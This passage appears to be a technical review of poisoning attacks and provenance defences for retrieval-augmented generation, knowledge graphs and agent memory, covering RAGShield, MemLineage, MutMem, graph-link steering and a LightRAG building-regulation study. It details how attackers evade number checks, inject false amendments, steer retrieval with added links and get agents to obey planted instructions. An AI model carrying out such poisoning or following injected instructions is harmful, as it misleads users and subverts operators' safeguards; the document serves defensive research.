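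That perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The first set of extraction rules failed to identify what 1,312 of the 2,205 numerical claims in the IRS passages referred to. Patil improved the rules until only five claims remained unidentified, then generated the attacks from the same passages. Attackers who knew about the rules got 43 of 139 attempts past the check by writing numbers in forms the software couldn't read, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred", "$15.5K" or "103.3% of the prior year amount". The check produced no false alarms on 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages, but those passages contained no government figures for it to examine.

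### Pinning the hash, and who may re-sign

Hashes detect in-place edits much better than embeddings do. Changing 1788 to 1789 barely moves a document's embedding but produces an entirely different hash. Patil therefore proposes hash pinning, in which the operator stores every document's hash when the system goes live and later checks that the documents still match.

RAGShield stores a hash in each document's signed record but never checks it again after ingestion. Repeating the check would take about 6 milliseconds per document, based on Patil's figures for normalising and hashing. That comes to ten minutes for 100,000 documents, or about 30 milliseconds for the five passages retrieved for one query. Checking passages as they are retrieved is safer than checking every night, because a nightly check leaves an altered figure in use until the next run.

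Pinning would catch someone who changes the stored text through a database administrator's account but has no signing key. It fails if that person can also change the stored hash, so the list of hashes needs to be signed or stored where database administrators can't write to it.

Signature checking also fails if the editor can re-sign the altered passage. The passage then has a matching hash, a valid signature and a current date, just as a genuine correction would. The operator can't forbid changes, because tax figures change every year. Patil also suggests requiring a new signature for every change, but that achieves little if the same person edits and signs.

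One answer is to separate those powers. In a later paper, *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) let the holder of an ordinary key add passages but required several editors' signatures to change or delete an existing one. They also kept a transparency log, a record of signed updates that makes it hard to alter past updates unnoticed. Together with the earlier version checks, these measures rejected all 12 attacks tried on the update process. An insider with one key could no longer change 1788 to 1789 alone. The protection then depends on whether the other editors compare the figure with its source or just approve the request.

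Software was no substitute for those editors. The two researchers tested a language model that classifies whether one text follows from another, hoping it would detect silently changed facts. Its AUROC was 0.18. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The model classified a near-copy with one altered fact as agreeing with the original. A simple alarm for near-duplicates scored 0.998, but an attacker could defeat it by paraphrasing the whole passage.

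Hashing the text also leaves the embeddings, which the retriever searches, unprotected. A publisher may supply them with the text to save time. An attacker who controls the embeddings can change which passages the system finds without changing the text. Signing both the text and the embeddings doesn't help if the attacker is the signer. In one test, the device accepted any embedding roughly close to the one it would have computed itself, with enough tolerance for a compressed model's rounding errors. Within that tolerance, the attackers got an unhelpful editorial note into the context for 94% of questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. The safest remedy is for the device to compute all the embeddings from the signed text, which took a Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for 1,745 short passages.

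### Does the bound follow?

Patil also offers a mathematical guarantee. Let *p* be the share of documents in the knowledge base with valid signatures, and suppose that the attacker can't produce one. Then, according to Patil's first theorem,

attack success rate ≤ (1 − *p*) × attack success rate without RAGShield

If 90% of the documents have signatures, attacks should succeed at most a tenth as often as before. In the proof, RAGShield rejects whatever the attacker injects, which leaves the signed documents and some older unsigned ones. The proof then limits the attacker to placing poison in the unsigned documents, so the success rate falls in proportion to their share of the collection.

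The last step doesn't follow, because a retriever picks the documents closest to the question rather than a random sample. Attackers write their documents to be close to it. The poisoned share of the few passages retrieved is what matters, and it can be large even when the poisoned share of the corpus is tiny.

Results from Mohanty and colleagues can be used to test the bound. They used a corpus of 2,681,468 passages, 100 target questions and five poisoned documents per question, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time with no defence. Suppose every original passage were signed and the system admitted unsigned documents on equal terms. Even with all 500 poisoned documents present at once, the unsigned share would be under 0.02%, so the bound would limit attack success to about 0.015%. The actual rate would still be 79%, because the signatures would not affect admission or ranking. An attacker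 may also need fewer than five documents per question. *DenialRAG* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single poisoned document was enough to produce a chosen wrong answer.

If the knowledge base rejects every new unsigned document, an outsider's success rate is zero whatever the value of *p*. Even if 90% of the older documents were unsigned, the base would be safe from new injections, provided that nobody can alter those documents and they contain no poison already. So the formula is needlessly loose when the system rejects unsigned documents and wrong when it admits them on equal terms. Patil's corollary, that attack success is zero when everything is signed, holds for outsiders.

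The formula would be right if each answer depended on exactly one document, the attacker could alter only existing unsigned documents, and questions were spread evenly over the corpus. A share 1 − *p* of the questions would then be exposed. The assumption of an even spread fails, however, because attackers choose their questions.

Trust scores reduce the damage from admitted documents, though the proof explicitly doesn't rely on them. In the Raspberry Pi experiments, the best match for a question had a mean similarity of 0.60 when the passages were genuine and 0.80 when they were poisoned, because the poison repeated the question. Multiplying by RAGShield's trust score of 0.1 for unsigned material would reduce the poisoned passage's score to 0.08, below almost any other passage. But a document with a verified web address can have a trust score of up to 0.5, which would give the poisoned passage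 0.40. It would then rank below a genuine agency publication at 0.48 but above a genuine inter-agency memo at 0.36. Ranking second may be enough for the attack to work, since the system retrieves five passages.

Patil designed the weaker levels of evidence but did not build them. The evaluation therefore did not cover a knowledge base with both signed and unsigned documents, which is what most agencies would have to start with.

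### When the baseline is already poisoned

The content checks compare new documents with old ones, which helps only if the old ones are right. Patil tested this by planting poison in the corpus before switching RAGShield on:

| Corpus already poisoned | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0–5.2% |
| 1% | 0% | 0–5.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 0–5.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 2.2–13.8% |
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 12.9% | 6.9–22.7% |

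Patil concludes that RAGShield withstands up to 2% and begins to fail at 5%, but the figures are too rough to place the limit so exactly. The intervals imply only 70 queries, so 5.7% is four queries. The document counts imply a corpus of about 225 documents, less than half the size of the main one. The intervals for 2% and 5% overlap, so the checks might already be failing at 2%.

The plateau at 12.9% could be the level at which every attack that can succeed does. In the main evaluation, the outsiders' attack succeeded 13.0% of the time with no defence. Patil instead takes the plateau as a sign that the corroboration and magnitude checks keep working when the baseline is corrupt. But both checks compare a new document with existing ones, so they depend on the baseline too. Patil does not report the undefended rate for this test, which would have settled the question.

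The number-comparing version depends on its sources in the same way. With three correct sources for each figure, it detected 83.3% of attacks in a separate test. When all three were poisoned, it detected 45.8%.

Signing can't repair a corpus that is already poisoned, and it can make matters worse. An operator who pins the hashes of all existing documents on the first day also pins any false ones. The check then accepts the false documents as valid and flags any correction to them as tampering.

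## Signed records in graph-structured agent memory

Patil's scheme signs a document as one block of text, which a reader can understand on its own. A triple's meaning may depend on neighbouring triples, and whether anyone ever reads it depends on links that other people wrote.

### Choosing what to sign

The smallest unit an operator can sign is a single triple. This works for "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" because both entities have permanent names, but it fails for unnamed nodes, which are common in RDF, the web standard for publishing triples. Suppose two files each describe a trial of metformin, and each calls its trial "node 1", a label that identifies the trial only within that file. If the publisher signs every triple separately, an attacker can combine the dose from one trial with the outcome of the other, and every signature remains valid.

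Signing a self-contained subgraph prevents this. The software starts with one triple, adds every other triple that contains one of its unnamed nodes, and does the same for each added triple until there are no more to add. The dose and the outcome of a trial then share one signature.

A single signature can also cover the whole graph. It detects any added, changed or missing triple, but every legitimate edit invalidates it too. Correcting one relation in Hetionet would require re-signing the whole graph, and the signature would not show which contributor wrote which relation. *A Framework for Iterative Signing of Graph Data on the Web* (Kasten, Scherp and Schauß, 2014) describes a framework that lets the operator choose how much of the graph each signature covers. The framework can also sign a graph that already contains signatures, so a curator can countersign a contributor's work.

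Whatever the unit, the signature has to cover properties as well as links. The forged security review in the code graph changed nothing else.

### Why a graph needs a canonical form

A hash depends on the exact order of the bytes, but the triples in a graph have no fixed order. Two databases can export the same facts in a different order, with different labels for the unnamed nodes, and produce different hashes. A signature check would then report tampering where there was none.

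Sorting the triples fixes their order, but the labels of unnamed nodes are harder to fix because the sorted order depends on them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains RDF, published a solution in 2024 as *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*. The algorithm first hashes the triples attached to each unnamed node. If a node's hash is unique, the algorithm uses it to assign the node's label. If several nodes have the same hash, the algorithm follows their links further out and compares possible labellings until it can choose one by a fixed rule. It then writes out the triples in sorted order so that they can be hashed.

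An attacker can exploit the tie-breaking step by submitting a graph full of near-identical unnamed nodes, which may take a very long time to label. Under the standard, software is therefore expected to stop processing such inputs.

### Deletions and the Merkle log

Suppose the operator of the toy medical graph signs each triple separately, and someone with database access deletes "metformin causes nausea". The remaining signatures are still valid, so checking them doesn't reveal the deletion.

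A Merkle log makes deletions detectable by hashing every entry, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. Removing or altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of the root can detect the change. Checking that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes.

The log shows that a record exists, but a search can still fail to return it. The log also doesn't stop another authorised writer from adding a misleading link, which it would record as a valid entry.

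### MemLineage follows a claim to its source

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on agent memory, where an agent stores what it has learned for use in later sessions. Users, tools and other agents may all write to it, and the agent adds its own summaries. If the agent summarises a false web page, the summary has the agent's genuine signature, a problem that document signing doesn't have.

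Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that records what each entry came from. Suppose an agent reads the planted abstract claiming that aspirin treats type 2 diabetes:

1. The system stores the abstract with a trust level of 3, meaning external. Level 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted material, and 2 derived from untrusted material.
2. The agent writes a summary. The system puts the text, the writer, the time, the trust level and a list of parent entries into a canonical form and signs them with the agent's Ed25519 key.
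3. It adds a hash of the entry's identifier and signature to a Merkle log. To delete an entry later, the system adds a deletion marker and keeps the original log record.
4. The abstract was in the model's context when the agent wrote the summary, so it becomes a parent. The link between them gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the abstract influenced the summary.
5. The summary inherits the worst trust level among its parents, counting only links whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*.
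6. In a later session, the system retrieves the summary, checks its signature and its place in the log, and shows the trust level beside the text. If the agent tries to take a sensitive action because of it, such as sending money, a gate can refuse.

The gate applies only to actions, so an agent asked an ordinary question about diabetes drugs could still repeat the false claim, with only the label as a warning. The label is therefore more useful than the gate for a curated knowledge base, whose main output is answers.

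The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This misses no parent that the system observed, but it marks a summary as untrusted whenever an external document was in the context, even if the document had no influence on the summary. Ouyang and Hou instead use a second language model to estimate the influence. The model's errors can accumulate along a chain of summaries. If the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each step, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the warning reaches the third summary but not the fifth, and a higher threshold would stop it sooner.

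### What the lineage test measured

The main test used a scripted agent instead of a language model:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an unregistered writer | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Poisoned entry under the agent's own key | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
| False source that the agent summarised | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |

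A script gives the same result every time, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would protect a real agent.

Evidence from live models is limited. In one test, an agent summarised an untrusted document, and in the next session it had a chance to send an email that the document called for. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model sent it, although the difference for GPT-5.4-mini could easily be chance. GPT-5.2 never sent the email under any condition, so its results can't show whether the defence works.

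Ouyang and Hou also tested six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool output. The attack succeeded on all six tasks both with no defence and with signatures alone, but on none with MemLineage. With MemLineage, though, the agent completed only two of the user's six tasks when the gate simply refused, and four when the gate replaced the attacker's recipient or amount with the value from a trusted bill. Those trusted values came from the benchmark's answer key, so a bank would need another reliable source for them.

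All four harmless scripted workflows still worked under MemLineage. A cruder design that withheld stored memories also blocked all three attacks in the table, but it broke all four workflows. A harder test used 13 harmless actions with trusted and untrusted text in the same context. A rule that refused whenever untrusted text was present allowed none of them, while checking the source of each argument separately allowed nine. None of these tests measured how often a live judge model would wrongly distrust a good entry.

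By default, the system also trusts any entry that has no parent above the threshold. The researchers got past the defence by leaving out the untrusted parent, by pushing its weight below the threshold, and by passing the claim through five summaries. Stricter settings stopped all three attacks. One of these settings, which refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, also broke one of the four harmless workflows, the one in which a user had written an instruction directly into memory.

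### Signing changes to existing memories

MemLineage signs entries when they are written, but a memory system may later change an entry's weight, which affects how prominently it appears in searches. Someone who lowers the weight of a true entry can make it hard to find without changing its text. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) signs weight changes too.

In this system, each memory has a retrieval weight between 0.1 and 3.0. When a memory proves helpful or unhelpful, the software multiplies its weight by exp(0.2*j*), where *j* lies between −1 and 1 and summarises all the feedback so far. One good outcome raises a weight of 1 to about 1.16. The software then signs the memory's identifier, old weight and new weight, and links the record to the previous change. A verifier can replay the history and check that it ends at the current weight in the database.

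The software rejected all seven kinds of unauthorised change that Saidi tried, including reusing a signature from another memory. Saidi also tampered with the database directly in four ways, and the verifier detected each one. These results concern changes made without the signing key. A change based on dishonest feedback would still have a valid signature. Each signed change took about 5 milliseconds and 966 bytes.

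A poisoning test shows the same limit for content. Saidi submitted 500 poisoned passages, five for each of 100 questions, and the system admitted all of them with valid provenance. A separate detector then labelled all 500 as probably poisoned, along with 4 of 18,808 legitimate memories. Poison reached the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions when searches ignored the labels, and for none when they used them. Using the labels also raised accuracy under attack from 40% to 65%. The detector found the poison, and the signatures protected its labels from tampering. However, Saidi had tuned the detector on the same test material, and it looked for groups of passages with the same unusual opening, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect attacks written another way.

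A follow-up, *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), describes a system that signs a receipt for each search, covering the results and their order, so that an independent verifier can detect if someone later removes or reorders any. Two versions of the verifier, written in different programming languages, agreed on all 72 test cases. Because the verifier only compares the results with the receipt, it cannot detect that the search missed a relevant record.

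### Authentic records, steered selection

Structural poisoning works at the selection step, and checking records one by one cannot detect it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, describe an agent that must transfer money to whichever of two authors was born first. Another agent with write access to the same memory adds six links. These push an unrelated but genuine passage to the top of the results, and the money goes to the wrong author. The attacker has forged nothing, and none of its records appear in the results.

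The attack works because the search ranks records by following links. HippoRAG2, one of the systems they tested, gives the entities in a question a fixed amount of score, lets it flow along the graph's links, and returns the five records that collect the most. The method is a version of PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A new link adds no score to the system but diverts some of it. If an attacker links the question's entities to a chosen record, that record gains approximately

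gain = (1 − *α*) × Σ *π*(*s*) × *W* / (*W* + *d*(*s*))

The sum runs over the question's entities *s*, where *π*(*s*) is an entity's score, *d*(*s*) is the total weight of its existing links, and *W* is the weight of the new link. *α* is the share of score that returns to the starting points at each step, which is 0.5 in HippoRAG2. The record enters the results if this gain exceeds the gap between its score and the fifth-ranked record's score.

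In one real case, four of a question's entities each had a score of about 0.001 and links with a total weight of 3. The fifth entity had a score of 0.012 and a total link weight of 20. Five new links of weight 1 added 0.00079 to a wrong record's score, which was more than the 0.00076 gap to fifth place, so the record took that place. All of these numbers come from the graph before the attack, so an operator can work out in advance which questions are exposed. On a graph that the team had not yet attacked, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.99.

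Neither of the signing systems above would obviously stop this attack. MemLineage relies on retrieval working correctly and checks the entries it returns, which are genuine here. MutMem signs changes to an entry's weight, but the attacker leaves the entry unchanged and adds links around it.

### The own-records rule

Fei and colleagues propose counting a writer's links only where they touch that writer's own records. If the attacker links the victim's entity to the victim's passage, a search run for the victim ignores the link. If the attacker links an entity to a passage that the attacker wrote, the link counts, but any influence has to pass through a record signed by the attacker. Applying the rule requires knowing who wrote each link, so it uses signed provenance in a way that checking individual records does not.

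The team compared defences on long conversations between two people, treating one speaker as the victim and the other as the attacker. More than half of the questions needed something that the other speaker had said. The first column of figures gives the average share of the needed records in the top five results without an attack. The others show how often at least one needed record was there under attack, when the attacker's links led to a wrong record or to an entity connected with the right one:

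| Defence | No attack | Links to a wrong record | Links to the right entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% | 47.2% |
| Refuse the other speaker's writes | 21.5% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Keep the records, drop all the links | 33.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Discard results within two links of a suspect link | 0.1% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

The own-records rule did almost as well as deleting exactly the attacker's links, which gave 59.1% but requires knowing which links those are. The rule caused no measurable loss on this graph, but it lost up to 3.2 percentage points on other graphs, where the second writer had supplied much of what the victim needed.

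Discarding results near a suspect link was worse than doing nothing. The attacker's links end at the victim's own entities, so the check discards the victim's records, including the right answer.

The harm varied a lot between systems. On these HippoRAG2 conversations, the attack lowered answer accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Graphiti, another graph memory, was much more vulnerable in a mode that ranks facts by how often people have mentioned them. The attacker only had to resubmit some of the victim's own true facts to push the fact needed for the answer out of the top ten. Among questions chosen because ten resubmissions were enough to do this, the agent had originally answered 66 correctly, and the attack made 70% of those answers wrong. With the own-records rule, all but one of the 66 stayed correct.

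A writer who knows the rule can still attach thousands of records to the entities in a question and absorb those entities' score. Fei and colleagues calculate that this could remove the right record from the results for at most 9.7% of questions. In most of those cases, one of the attacker's records also appeared in the results, where an authorship check could detect it. An attacker with many identities is a harder case because the limit applies to each writer separately.

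The rule also requires several distinguishable writers. When a single pipeline builds a graph from many sources, every link has the same author unless the operator attributes each link to its source. The rule cannot distinguish the victim from someone who has stolen the victim's key.

### When a withdrawn fact stays in use

A signature also remains valid after the fact it covers becomes outdated. Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it for the historical record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five of these systems stop giving such entries to agents. With no attacker involved, they loaded each system with a withdrawn policy that permitted something harmful, such as exporting personal data, and a newer policy that prohibited it.

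Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then chose the harmful action in 44.2% of 810 trials. With mem0 the rate was 42.1%, but only after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. The models received both policies as plain text, with no indication of which was current. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts reduced the combined rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. Removing withdrawn entries before they reached the model reduced it to zero.

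That filter stops working once an agent has saved its own conclusion. When the researchers saved each harmful decision as a new entry, the memory treated it as current. Even after they removed the withdrawn policy from the results, later agents chose the harmful action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers wrote the entries directly. When they passed the decisions through Graphiti's normal process, it kept only 22 of 358 as current entries, and later agents chose the harmful action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

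Asking a second agent to review the decision offered little protection. A reviewer that queried the same memory chose the harmful action in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had done so. Even when the first agent saved nothing, the reviewer agreed with it 81.7% of the time because both had read the same withdrawn policy.

### Who wrote it, and what supports it

Withdrawing a source properly means finding everything that depends on it. A derivation graph like MemLineage's records these dependencies, but MemLineage fixes an entry's trust level when it signs the entry. If a source that looked reliable turns out to be false, someone has to recalculate the trust levels of its descendants.

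*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) treats authorship and support as separate properties. A signature establishes who wrote a claim. The claim has support if the recorded evidence behind it meets the operator's policy, and it keeps that support only while at least one complete set of sources remains valid. Suppose an agent's note that metformin treats type 2 diabetes rests on a drug label and, independently, on a preprint. If the preprint is retracted, the note is still supported by the label. A note based only on the preprint would lose its support, even though its signature is still valid.

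MemLineage's rule is stricter, since one influential untrusted parent makes an entry untrusted even if good sources support it. An attacker could use this to cast doubt on true facts by getting unreliable text into the context where the agent writes them down. He and Yu's rule avoids this, but it needs a record of which sources are sufficient by themselves, which a list of what was in the context doesn't provide.

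They also count two sources as independent only if tracing both back through the graph leads to entirely different origins, so three summaries of one preprint count as a single source. In 24 hand-written cases, their rules let through none of 19 unsupported claims and kept all five supported ones. A simpler rule based only on source labels let through 18 of the 19. The two researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and no language model was involved, so this shows that the rules match their intent. The definition of independence also relies on the recorded origins. If an attacker posts the same false claim in two preprints under different names, the preprints count as two origins, and a policy that requires two independent sources would accept the claim.

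## Poisoned source texts in a building-regulation graph

The authorship and support checks described so far apply to records that a person or an agent wrote. In many knowledge graphs, a language model extracts the records from documents. If the pipeline signs what it extracts, false triples from a planted document get valid signatures.

### From document to graph to answer

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, set out the steps in Microsoft's GraphRAG software:

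1. The software splits the documents into chunks, which are short passages.
2. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and relations it finds there.
3. The software merges these small graphs, so that an entity mentioned in many chunks becomes one node.
4. It groups closely connected entities into communities, and a language model writes a summary of each.
5. When somebody asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant summaries and a language model answers from them.

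LightRAG writes a short description of each entity instead of community summaries, as *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) notes. It also stores descriptions of relations. To answer a question, according to *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), it finds similar entities and relations, adds their neighbours, trims the list to a length limit and looks up the chunks they came from. The model's prompt then contains entities, relations and chunks.

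A false document enters at the first step. By the time somebody asks a question, its claim may exist as a chunk, a relation and part of a description, and a defence that removes only one of these leaves the others in place.

Extraction also produces errors without an attacker. *RAGU* (2026) reports that extracting everything in a single pass gives noisy, duplicated entities. *Less is More* (2025) reports that outdated or incorrect facts in the source texts become false triples. An odd-looking entry in an extracted graph is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

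### Four attacks on 150 questions

One study measured the effect of poisoned source texts on a curated collection. The test system ran LightRAG on the UK's Approved Documents, which are official guidance on meeting the building regulations, and the government's manual to those regulations. LightRAG turned the two volumes into 850 chunks, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The researcher wrote 150 questions about them, 93 of which concerned life safety, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. He registered the hypotheses and statistical tests on 4 October 2026, before running any attack.

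All four attacks added ordinary documents to the collection and left LightRAG to process them:

| Attack | What the planted documents claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A false value, in the style of a regulation | Succeeded on 33 of 150 targets |
| Graph | A false scope for a rule, linked to an entity that other parts of the regulations share | Succeeded on 22 of 150 targets |
| False amendment | A 2026 amendment had changed a value | All 18 answers repeated the claim |
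| Adaptive | Variants of the graph attack, each designed to evade one defence | No better than the graph attack |

The text and graph attacks used five passages per question. Each question was asked three times, and a target counted as a success if the attack worked at least twice.

He had predicted that the graph attack would do better, because one shared entity can affect many questions, but it did worse. The text attack succeeded on twenty targets where the graph attack failed, and the graph attack succeeded on nine where the text attack failed. This is only suggestive evidence of a real difference, because the result is not significant after correcting for seven tests. The text attack also worked when LightRAG searched only the chunks and not the graph, lowering accuracy on the targeted questions from 91.5% to 70.7%.

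The success counts understate the damage. With five planted passages, about six in ten answers omitted the correct value, though only about one in four gave the attacker's value instead. The system still had the correct evidence, as a typical answer cited about 12 references, roughly five planted and seven genuine.

The false amendments damaged answers in a way that the strict definition of success did not cover. For one question about stair widths, the answers attributed the true figure of 800 mm to the 2019 edition and added that a 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Because the correct value was present, the scoring never counted the attack as a success and marked many of these answers as correct, even though a builder would have used the false figure. Any automatic check that only looks for the right number in the answer has this weakness.

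Readers could not have spotted the wrong answers from their tone. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on both the clean collection and one with planted text. On the poisoned collection, it gave its top rating to 134 answers to targeted questions, and only 11.9% of those were correct.

### Three layers in eight combinations

He then built three defences, each of which could be on or off.

The retrieval filter relies mainly on provenance. A manifest lists the official documents with a hash of each. A chunk from a listed document with a matching hash gets a trust score of 2, and a chunk that the filter can't trace to the manifest gets −1. The filter combines this score with the chunk's similarity to the question and some outlier evidence, such as whether the chunk nearly duplicates others, and passes the best-ranked chunks to the model. The manifest is unsigned, but it serves the same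 purpose as a list of signed documents as long as nobody can tamper with it.

The graph check compares numerical relations with a table of 145 official values and removes those that contradict it.

The citation check runs after the model writes its answer. A second language model tests whether each sentence follows from the evidence it cites. If it can't confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

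He ran all eight combinations against the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones:

| Layers switched on | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Clean questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
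| Filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Graph and citation checks | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

The registered target was an attack success rate of at most 7.9%, half the undefended rate. Six of the seven defended combinations met it, but the two with a rate of zero were among the least useful systems in the table. Every combination with the citation check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. Each also answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than the system with no defence, and lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean questions.

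The citation check did not identify false claims. In these runs it never reported a contradiction, and every refusal came after it failed to confirm a sentence. This was partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. Citing exact passages might reduce refusals, but a planted passage would still support the false answer. Without the retrieval filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The checking model's confidence was higher for those than for the correct answers.

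The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered about half of the questions, and the planted text usually made false claims about where a rule applied instead of changing a number, which left the check with nothing to contradict. Even when the check removed a relation, the planted chunk stayed in the prompt.

That leaves the retrieval filter, which doubled the share of correct answers under attack without evaluating any content or refusing anything. In one run with all the layers on, about 55 planted chunks per poisoned question were candidates for retrieval, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document.

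It did not reduce accuracy on clean questions, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless, because every chunk in the clean collection came from a listed document. All the chunks therefore had the same trust score, which couldn't change their order. In the separate test that He had registered for this purpose, accuracy did not change, but the lower confidence bound was a loss of 4.64 points, just inside the permitted 5. A variant that measured outliers by a different search through the graph lost 32 points. Since the trust scores were equal, the outlier evidence must have caused that loss by pushing genuine chunks out of the prompt.

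He did not run the defences against the text attack, which had succeeded more often. The adaptive attackers are also a weak test of the filter, because they made one attempt each, without revising their text in response to the defence, and none targeted the gap that He later found.

### The claims that got past the filter

With only the filter on, the attack succeeded in 5 of 216 answers, none of which cited a planted chunk. With the graph check added, there were four such answers. On the clean collection, none of 450 answers counted as a success for the same false values, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

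He captured the full prompt three times for each of two questions where this had happened in a later run. The false claim appeared in the relation descriptions of all six prompts, in the entity descriptions of four, and in the chunks of none.

LightRAG writes its descriptions when it indexes the documents, before the filter runs. Suppose an official document gives a stair width of 800 mm and a planted one states that an amendment raised it to 900 mm. LightRAG merges both accounts into one description of the stair, which might include both figures. The description doesn't record which document each figure came from, so the filter has no hash to look up. When a user asks a question, the filter withholds the planted chunk, but the model still receives the planted claim through the description.

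The graph check couldn't stop this because it examined only numerical relations, and the citation check examined only the finished answer. He had designed each layer to check a particular kind of object, and none to check descriptions.

How often the leak happens under attack is uncertain. He captured prompts for only two poisoned questions, both chosen because the attack had succeeded. The count of four or five successful answers is a minimum, because a false claim can reach the prompt without changing the answer. An attacker who knew about the gap could also write text meant to survive extraction, which nobody tried here.

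### A genuine amendment takes the same route

A filter that rejects every unlisted document will also reject a legitimate one that nobody has added to the list yet. To measure that cost, He added a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and wrote 20 questions whose answers depend on it. The filter was on throughout:

| Status of the amendment | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 of 20 |
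| In the collection, not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the collection and the manifest | 16 of 20 |

Leaving the amendment off the manifest did not hurt accuracy, since the difference between 17 and 16 is noise. A working filter should bring the middle row down close to the top one.

He looked for the reason in the prompts. Sixteen of the questions concerned parts of the amendment with wording distinctive enough to recognise. He captured three prompts for each while the amendment was off the manifest. The amendment's wording appeared in the entity or relation descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions, but not in the chunks of any of the 48 prompts. When the amendment was absent from the collection, its wording did not appear in any prompt.

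So the filter had wrongly rejected the amendment every time, and this did no harm only because the rejection didn't work. If the leak were closed, accuracy on these questions might fall towards 3 in 20 until somebody registered the amendment. That would matter because users of building regulations particularly need to know about new amendments.

The main recommendation is to check documents before indexing. If LightRAG never reads an unlisted document, no description can contain that document's claims. The operator then has to register official amendments promptly, through a process that authenticates and logs each addition. Descriptions also need their own provenance, which could be recorded with parent links like those MemLineage keeps for an agent's summaries.

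### Medical abstracts in a trusted stream

Checking documents before they enter a graph does not help when the graph is meant to accept them. In 2024, Yang and colleagues studied a graph built from 3,818,528 medical abstracts, where new papers arrive constantly and nobody registers them individually. The extraction software, which was older than today's GraphRAG systems, recognised the names of drugs, diseases and genes and classified the grammatical connection between them. The researchers had a language model write one false abstract promoting a chosen drug for a chosen disease, added it to the collection and rebuilt the graph. This moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

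One abstract among millions can do this because the true abstracts don't contradict it. When papers disagreed about how two entities were related, the software took the majority view, but if no other paper connected the two, it accepted the false claim. Rare and new drugs were therefore easier to promote, and larger graphs with more kinds of entity were harder to manipulate.

The team tried two defences. The first scored how plausible each extracted link was and discarded the least plausible. The promoted drugs still rose substantially at its low and medium settings. The strictest setting limited their rise much more, but it also discarded many real links and made the graph less useful. The second defence asked GPT-4 to judge the text of each abstract, and 78.2% of the false abstracts passed even when it was strict. Human evaluators also found the false abstracts hard to tell from real ones.

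A graph built from preprints was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers, which supports choosing sources carefully. The researchers put the false abstract into both collections themselves, so the comparison measures how much it affected each graph but not how likely a journal would be to publish it.

### A few changed words

Wen and colleagues asked what an attacker could do by editing a few words in a source the operator already trusts, such as a Wikipedia page, without adding any documents. They tested two attacks on single long documents, including *The Little Prince* and Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War.

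The targeted attack rewrites the few passages that matter most for one question. It produced the attacker's answer for 91% of questions on average across three documents. The paper's headline figure of 48 changed words is the minimum, and the average was between 155 and 334 words per question, still less than 1% of the text.

The universal attack does not target a particular question. It makes pronouns and other references slightly vaguer, so that the software fails to link passages about the same thing. One entity becomes several, which breaks the relations that ran through it. Changing 60 of 134,072 words reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's software and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Canary queries might detect this drop more easily than one altered answer. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to references, reduced accuracy only to 85% on both.

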